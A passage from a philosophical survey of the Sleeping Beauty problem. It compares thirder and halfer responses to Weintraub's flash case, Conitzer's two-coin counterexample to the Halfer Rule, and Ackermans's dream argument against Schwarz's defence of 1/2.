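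He makes the same argument without the poster. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that "today is Tuesday and the coin lands heads" is false, and she remains certain of this on Monday. But on Sunday she is equally certain that "today is Tuesday and the coin lands tails" is false, because she knows it is Sunday. Elga and Lewis both think that when she wakes she must again treat the tails sentence as possibly true. If she may still rule out the heads sentence, that is because she would be asleep if it were true.

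Hawley could avoid this by appealing to his view that Beauty should be certain it is Monday whenever she wakes. She could then be sure of the poster even in the changed experiment. But if she is certain it is Monday, she can already rule out heads-and-Tuesday, so the poster would be unnecessary.

It would also make his reasoning circular. His main argument for that certainty has two premises, that her credence in heads is 1/2 on waking and that her credence in heads given that it is Monday is also 1/2. For him, as for any double halfer who keeps conditionalization, these premises leave no credence for Tuesday. He supports the first premise by saying that waking brings no relevant evidence, which the poster was supposed to help show.

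Hawley gives a separate reason for the policy of always believing that it is Monday. Because of the drug, Beauty will have the same beliefs about the day at both wakings, so being certain of the truth on Monday means being certain of a falsehood on Tuesday if the coin lands tails. Being right on Monday, and perhaps never wrong, might be the best compromise. He says that this is not enough to establish the policy.

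### Groisman's two questions

Groisman thinks thirders don't need Weintraub's distinction. In his view, 1/2 and 1/3 are correct answers to different questions. The probability of heads "under the setup of coin tossing" is 1/2, while the probability that the present waking is a heads-waking "under the setup of wakening" is 1/3. Beauty can hold both credences at once, so she has no change of mind for new evidence to explain.

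His machine with the coloured balls is meant to show that the two questions differ, since adding a green ball to the box and drawing one from the full box are different events, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/3. (Groisman calls this 1/3 the average number of green balls per toss, but that number is 1/2, and 1/3 is the green share of the balls.)

The two probabilities can differ because the ball drawn may come from any of the tosses. If the machine tosses the coin only once, the box holds either one green ball or two reds, and the probability of drawing a green one is 1/2, the same as the probability of heads. With two tosses it is 5/12, Burock's average for two runs. The probability comes close to 1/3 only when the box contains balls from many tosses. Beauty's experiment has one toss, and every waking in it follows that toss, so the box alone doesn't show that her answer should be 1/3.

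The researchers ask Beauty when she is awake, so Groisman takes them to mean the second question, and his answer is 1/3. But in her case the two questions can't have different answers, as they do for the balls, because she knows that the present waking is a heads-waking if and only if the coin landed heads. If she were 1/3 confident that it is a heads-waking and 1/2 confident that the coin landed heads, she would have different credences in two statements that she knows to be either both true or both false.

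Beauty therefore needs a single credence in heads when she wakes. Her credence was 1/2 on Sunday, so if it is now 1/3, it has changed. Groisman attributes the difference to the setup of wakening, but Beauty knew about that setup on Sunday. She could not have known then that she is now at one of the wakings it produces, and Weintraub says this is the information she gains.

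## Whether the flash case matches Sleeping Beauty

Weintraub's flash case shows that an experience can be evidence about a coin even when the subject knew she was going to have it. Her critics accept this but deny that the same is true of Beauty, because the subject of the flash experiment might have seen green instead of red, whereas Beauty could never have found out that she was not awake. The year before Weintraub's paper, Bradley raised the same kind of objection to Dorr's variant with two amnesia drugs.

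### Green flashes and missed wakings

In Dorr's variant, Beauty wakes with a credence in heads of 1/2. With probability 1/4 her memories of Monday return and her credence rises to 1, and with probability 3/4 they don't and it falls to 1/3. Her expected credence after either change is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as her credence on waking.

In the flash case, too, the possible changes in credence balance out. Before the subject takes in the colour, she thinks red and green equally likely, so her expected credence after taking it in is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. In the original problem, however, if waking lowers Beauty's credence in heads to 1/3, no other experience could have raised it instead.

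Burock makes this objection to Weintraub directly. He says the subject can update on a green flash as well as a red one, but Beauty will never update on not being awake, however often the researchers repeat the experiment. If she sleeps through Tuesday, nothing happens that could prompt her to change her credences. The prompt need not be conscious, since a machine with a timer and a sensor could register that something had failed to happen by a set time, but Burock finds no prompt of even this kind in Beauty's sleep.

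Burock makes the same complaint about a case that Karlander and Spectre credit to John Hawthorne. Beauty is awake on both days, with her memory erased in between. A bell rings at six o'clock on Monday however the coin lands, but on Tuesday it rings only if the coin landed tails. When she hears it, her credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Burock agrees, but points out that if she had heard no bell at six, she would have been certain of heads.

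Karlander and Spectre consider this difference superficial because people only happen to be unable to reason while asleep. If Beauty could reason in her sleep, and a bell took the place of waking, her situation would be the same as in the bell case. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, similarly notes that a Beauty who could recognise in her sleep that no one had woken her would then be certain of heads. Counting that possibility brings her expected credence in heads back to 1/2, since 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. Burock refuses to count it because Beauty never actually holds that credence of 1.

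### Evidence whose opposite no one could learn

Wenmackers's *The Snow White problem* (2017) credits Weintraub as the first to argue that Beauty learns something new by waking, and tries to show how this new information can be relevant. In its example, a witch tosses a fair coin and offers Snow White an apple, which is poisoned and kills instantly if the coin lands heads but is harmless if it lands tails. Snow White knows this, eats the apple and finds herself alive. Her credence in heads should drop from 1/2 to 0, although she could never have learned that she was dead.

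If we averaged only the credences that Snow White might hold after eating the apple, we would get 0 instead of 1/2, but no one would conclude that she should stay at 1/2. Her death would have been an event, unlike Beauty's undisturbed sleep, but she would have had no credence to update after it. A person can therefore learn from evidence whose opposite she could not have learned, so Burock's requirement is too strong as a general rule.

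He could also point out that Snow White might not have survived, whereas Beauty was certain to wake at least once. Wenmackers acknowledges this difference and tries to remove it with a story about a man who draws medals from a box of 1,000 until it is empty. The box holds one gold medal after heads and two after tails, and the rest are silver. Whenever he draws silver, a gas knocks him out and erases his memory before he can notice, so he only finds himself holding gold. Wenmackers says the man's credence in heads should then be 1/3. But a halfer about Beauty will answer 1/2 for the same reasons, so the story adds little to the case against halfers.

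A red flash was also certain to come, but the subject could have seen green instead. Snow White could not have learned the opposite of what she learned, but her survival was not certain. Beauty's waking was certain, and she could not have learned the opposite. A halfer can accept the verdicts on both examples and say that waking is not evidence because it combines these two features. Neither example refutes this, but the halfer needs to explain why the two features together prevent waking from being evidence when neither would do so alone.

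### What halfers can say about the flashes

Conitzer describes a rule that Lewisian halfers could use to explain the flash case. Under this rule, Beauty treats her present experience as a random draw from all her waking experiences in the experiment. For the flashes, the rule gives the familiar credence of 1/6 in each of the six possibilities, and so 1/3 in heads on seeing red.

In the original problem, every experience the draw could pick is a waking. Being awake therefore has probability 1 on both heads and tails, and Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2. By contrast, on this account, seeing red is informative in the flash case because some of the subject's experiences are not red.

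A smaller version of the flash case shows a drawback of this reply. Suppose the researchers show one red and one green flash after heads, and two red flashes after tails. The Lewisian halfer's credence in heads on seeing red is again 1/3. Now suppose they let the subject sleep instead of showing her the green flash. She then wakes once after heads and twice after tails, as Beauty does, so the Lewisian halfer's credence in heads on seeing red becomes 1/2. So on this view, cancelling a green flash at another time changes how strongly a red flash supports tails.

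Conitzer raises this difficulty with his own example. The halfer has to let a credence depend on whether Beauty would be awake in other conditions, which she could easily tell apart from her present ones. He says this may seem unappealing and that thirders don't need to do it.

Her credence in heads at least changes gradually with the chance of a green flash. If the researchers show the green flash with probability *p* and otherwise let her sleep, the chance that her present waking is a red one is 1 − *p*/2 after heads and 1 after tails. Her credence in heads on seeing red is then (2 − *p*)/(4 − *p*), which is 1/3 if *p* is 1, 3/7 if *p* is 1/2, and about 0.499 if *p* is 1/100. If only the possibility of seeing green mattered, her credence would drop from 1/2 to 1/3 given any chance of a green flash. Burock would therefore do better to rely on this kind of sampling than on whether she could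 learn the opposite.

Other halfers can reject Weintraub's 1/3. Under what Rachael Briggs named the Halfer Rule, Beauty discards the possible worlds that her evidence rules out and rescales her credences in the others. She ignores how many of her experiences in each world fit the evidence. There is at least one red flash however the coin lands, so seeing red rules out neither outcome, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2, as it would if she saw green.

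Conitzer's counterexample to this rule uses two fair coins. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday and Tuesday, erasing her memory in between. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which coin she is looking at. If she sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

Her credence that the two coins match should clearly be 1/2, because the result of one fair coin is no evidence about whether the other matches it. But under the Halfer Rule, if she sees heads, she discards only the world in which both coins landed tails. Three worlds remain, each with credence 1/3, and the coins match in only one of them, so her credence that they match falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails, so she knows on Sunday that it will fall whatever she sees.

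Conitzer then has the researchers tell her the day. If she has seen heads, learning that it is Monday or that it is Tuesday leaves two worlds, and her credence that the coins match returns to 1/2. So while her credence is 1/3, she is certain that it will be 1/2 in a few minutes, with no sleep or memory loss in between. Conitzer considers this an especially serious violation of the Reflection Principle, which he says halfers often use to support 1/2.

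| | Heads, on seeing a red flash | Heads, on waking in the original problem | The two coins match, on seeing heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Follower of the Halfer Rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The rule may not support the answer 1/2 even in the original problem. In *A challenge for halfers*, Dorr puts a skylight in Beauty's room, so she sees the weather as soon as she wakes. Each day's weather is one of *n* equally likely kinds, independent of the other day's weather and of the coin. Suppose she sees rain. The probability that she sees rain at some waking is 1/*n* after heads and 2/*n* − 1/*n*² after tails, because tails gives her two chances to see it. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence in heads becomes 1/(3 − 1/*n*), which is White's formula with 1/*n* in place of *c*. With ten kinds of weather, her credence is about 0.345, and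 she knows in advance that it will take this value whatever weather she sees.

Conitzer's example is strong evidence against the Halfer Rule, and so against using that rule to dismiss Weintraub's figure for the flashes. The example does not refute the Lewisian halfer, who gives the right answer about the two coins and accepts 1/3 for the flashes.

### Burock's extra days asleep

Burock also argues that treating waking as evidence leads to absurd results when Beauty sleeps longer. Suppose that after heads, the researchers wake her on Monday and then let her sleep for seven more days. After tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday and end the experiment on Wednesday, as before. Horgan's method requires preliminary probabilities for the days she sleeps through as well as the days she wakes.

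If all ten days of the experiment get equal probability, heads starts with probability 8/10, which is hard to justify for a fair coin. If heads and tails each start at 1/2 instead, each of the two tails days gets 1/4 and each of the eight heads days gets 1/16. Beauty then rules out the seven sleeping days, and her credence in heads is (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/2) = 1/9. With *n* sleeping days, her credence is 1/(*n* + 2), so the researchers could bring it arbitrarily close to zero by letting her sleep longer after a heads-waking.

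A thirder can reply that Burock has counted eight days after heads and only two after tails, although the same days pass either way. If we count all eight days for both outcomes, there are sixteen combinations of coin and day, each with probability 1/16. When Beauty wakes during the experiment, she rules out the seven days on which she would be asleep after heads. She also rules out the six later days after tails, when she would know that the experiment was over. Three equally likely combinations are left, and only one has heads, so her credence in heads is 1/3 however many days we count.

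Wenmackers imposes a similar condition on her boxes of medals. Both boxes must contain the same total number of medals, though what that number is makes no difference. Similarly, the length of Beauty's spell in her version does not depend on the coin.

The reply answers Burock's arithmetic, but it requires Beauty to ignore that the experiment is still running, as well as that she is awake. It also raises the question of whether days when Beauty doesn't exist should count.

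Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, discusses a machine that scans and destroys a traveller, then recreates the traveller on one moon if a coin lands heads or on two moons if it lands tails. Schwarz suggests that the traveller's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/2, while Beauty's supports it only to degree 1/3, because she still exists on Tuesday after heads. If this is right, it would matter whether the researchers let Beauty sleep after a heads-waking or killed her. Elga's two comparisons don't involve heads-and-Tuesday, so they would give 1/3 either way.

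### A dream before waking

Ackermans tries to give Beauty the four credences that Horgan could only ask her to imagine. In his version, she has a lucid dream, one in which she knows she is dreaming, early on both Monday and Tuesday. She can reason perfectly well in it. The researchers then wake her, unless it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. (Wenmackers had briefly used a lucid dreamer to make a similar point.)

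Ackermans's first premise is that Beauty's credence in heads during the dream is 1/2. She would be dreaming whichever way the coin fell, so dreaming gives her no evidence about the coin. He argues that Lewis in particular has to agree, because the only evidence waking Beauty has that dreaming Beauty lacks is that the researchers have woken her today, which Lewis considers irrelevant.

The second premise is that she can't rule out heads-and-Tuesday while dreaming. The researchers erase her memory of Monday, so a dream on Tuesday would seem the same to her as one on Monday. She must therefore give heads-and-Tuesday positive credence, which leaves less than 1/2 for H1.

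When the researchers wake her, she conditionalizes on being woken and rules out heads-and-Tuesday. If *x* was her dreaming credence in H1, her credence in heads is now *x*/(*x* + 1/2), which is less than 1/2 if *x* is less than 1/2. For example, if *x* was 0.4, her credence in heads is now 4/9. Lewisian halfers already allow Beauty to conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday, so Ackermans thinks they have to allow it here too.

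He adds two assumptions about the dream to get exactly 1/3. Beauty gives Monday and Tuesday equal credence, as Elga's restricted principle of indifference requires, and she treats the day as independent of the coin. Each of the four combinations of coin and day then has credence 1/4, and her credence in heads on waking is 1/3, as in Horgan's calculation.

Because Beauty really holds these credences before she wakes, Ackermans can use ordinary conditionalization from an earlier time to a later one. This avoids Pust's objection to Horgan's preliminary probabilities. It also avoids Bradley's objection to Dorr, since Beauty still never learns that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads.

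But Burock could accept that this case matches the original and deny the update, because dreaming Beauty can learn that someone has woken her but can't learn that no one will. This would differ from his reply to the bell and flash cases, where he accepts the update but denies that they match the original.

Ackermans gives an example against such a restriction. You don't know which day of June it is and give all thirty days equal credence. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, you will die within five seconds unless today is 1 June. Five seconds later, you are still alive. Conditionalization lowers your credence in heads to (1/60) / (1/60 + 1/2) = 1/31. The kind of update that would save Lewisian halfing leaves it at 1/2, so you would be 50 per cent confident that the coin landed heads and today is 1 June. That is hard to believe, but your survival was not certain, as with Snow White.

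A halfer could also say that dreams change the problem. Ackermans replies that dreams were never excluded from the original story, and that Beauty's memory of a dream she would have had anyway is not evidence about the coin. If the same relevant evidence always permits the same credences, and the answer is 1/3 when Beauty dreams, then 1/2 is wrong when she doesn't. Even a Beauty who never dreams can work out what she would have believed in a dream and what she should have concluded on waking.

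His argument does not work against double halfers, as he says. They can deny that information about one's position in time should change one's credence about the coin in this way.

### Schwarz's defence of 1/2

Schwarz rejects the principle that the same evidence always permits the same credences. He agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3, but thinks her earlier beliefs should also constrain what she believes. Since she may lose information on Monday night, she should update in whatever way she expects on Sunday will make her later credences most accurate.

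Whatever credences Beauty adopts on waking, she will hold them once after heads and twice after tails. Schwarz averages their accuracy over the two tails-wakings, so the heads-waking (H1) has a weight of 1/2 and the tails-wakings (T1 and T2) have 1/4 each. Lewis's credences are the most accurate on this measure. Adding the two scores instead would favor a credence of 1/3 in heads, but Schwarz thinks adding has absurd consequences. For example, someone unsure of a theory on which people constantly split into copies would have to grow ever more confident of it without any relevant evidence.

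This gives Schwarz a principled reason to treat the comparison cases differently from the original. In Dorr's variant, Beauty will hold her new credences twice however the coin lands, so Schwarz's method gives 1/3 there and 1/2 in the original. Likewise, the subject in the flash case sees three flashes however the coin lands, so Schwarz can accept Weintraub's figure there too.

Ackermans answers that Schwarz has changed the story. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. Ackermans concedes that the dream argument fails there, because after heads she would remember Monday when she dreamed on Tuesday. But in Lewis's version, they erase that memory however the coin lands. If it lands heads, Beauty wakes on Wednesday with no memories since Sunday, so her Wednesday credences also come directly from her Sunday policy. Averaging over Monday and Wednesday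 halves the weight of H1 to 1/4, and her Monday credence in heads becomes 1/3. In Elga's version, where the drug also erases Tuesday's waking, it becomes 3/7. Ackermans lists Weintraub among those who have the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday whichever way the coin lands.

What Beauty will remember on Wednesday should not affect her answer on Monday, so Ackermans repairs the method on Schwarz's behalf. The new rule averages only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. It gives 1/2 in all three versions and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, as Lewis wanted. With dreams, it gives each of the four dreaming possibilities 1/4, and conditionalizing on being woken then leads to 1/3. A halfer who adopts it can therefore say that dreams do make a difference. Ackermans calls this the most plausible defence of Lewisian halfing. (In the January 2026 version of his preprint, Ackermans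 had answered Schwarz differently, by arguing that the same accuracy principle could support both answers.)

His final objection is that if Beauty cares about accuracy, she should also care about the accuracy of her credences a little later, after the researchers have told her that it is Monday. If she gives these the same weight as her credences on waking and measures inaccuracy by Brier's rule, the best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. This is a problem for the repaired rule, but not a decisive one, because the figure depends on both of those choices, and Schwarz averages only over credences that come directly from an update and expressly declines to average over a person's whole future. The result helps the thirder only by showing that counting more of Beauty's future moves this method's answer away from 1/2.
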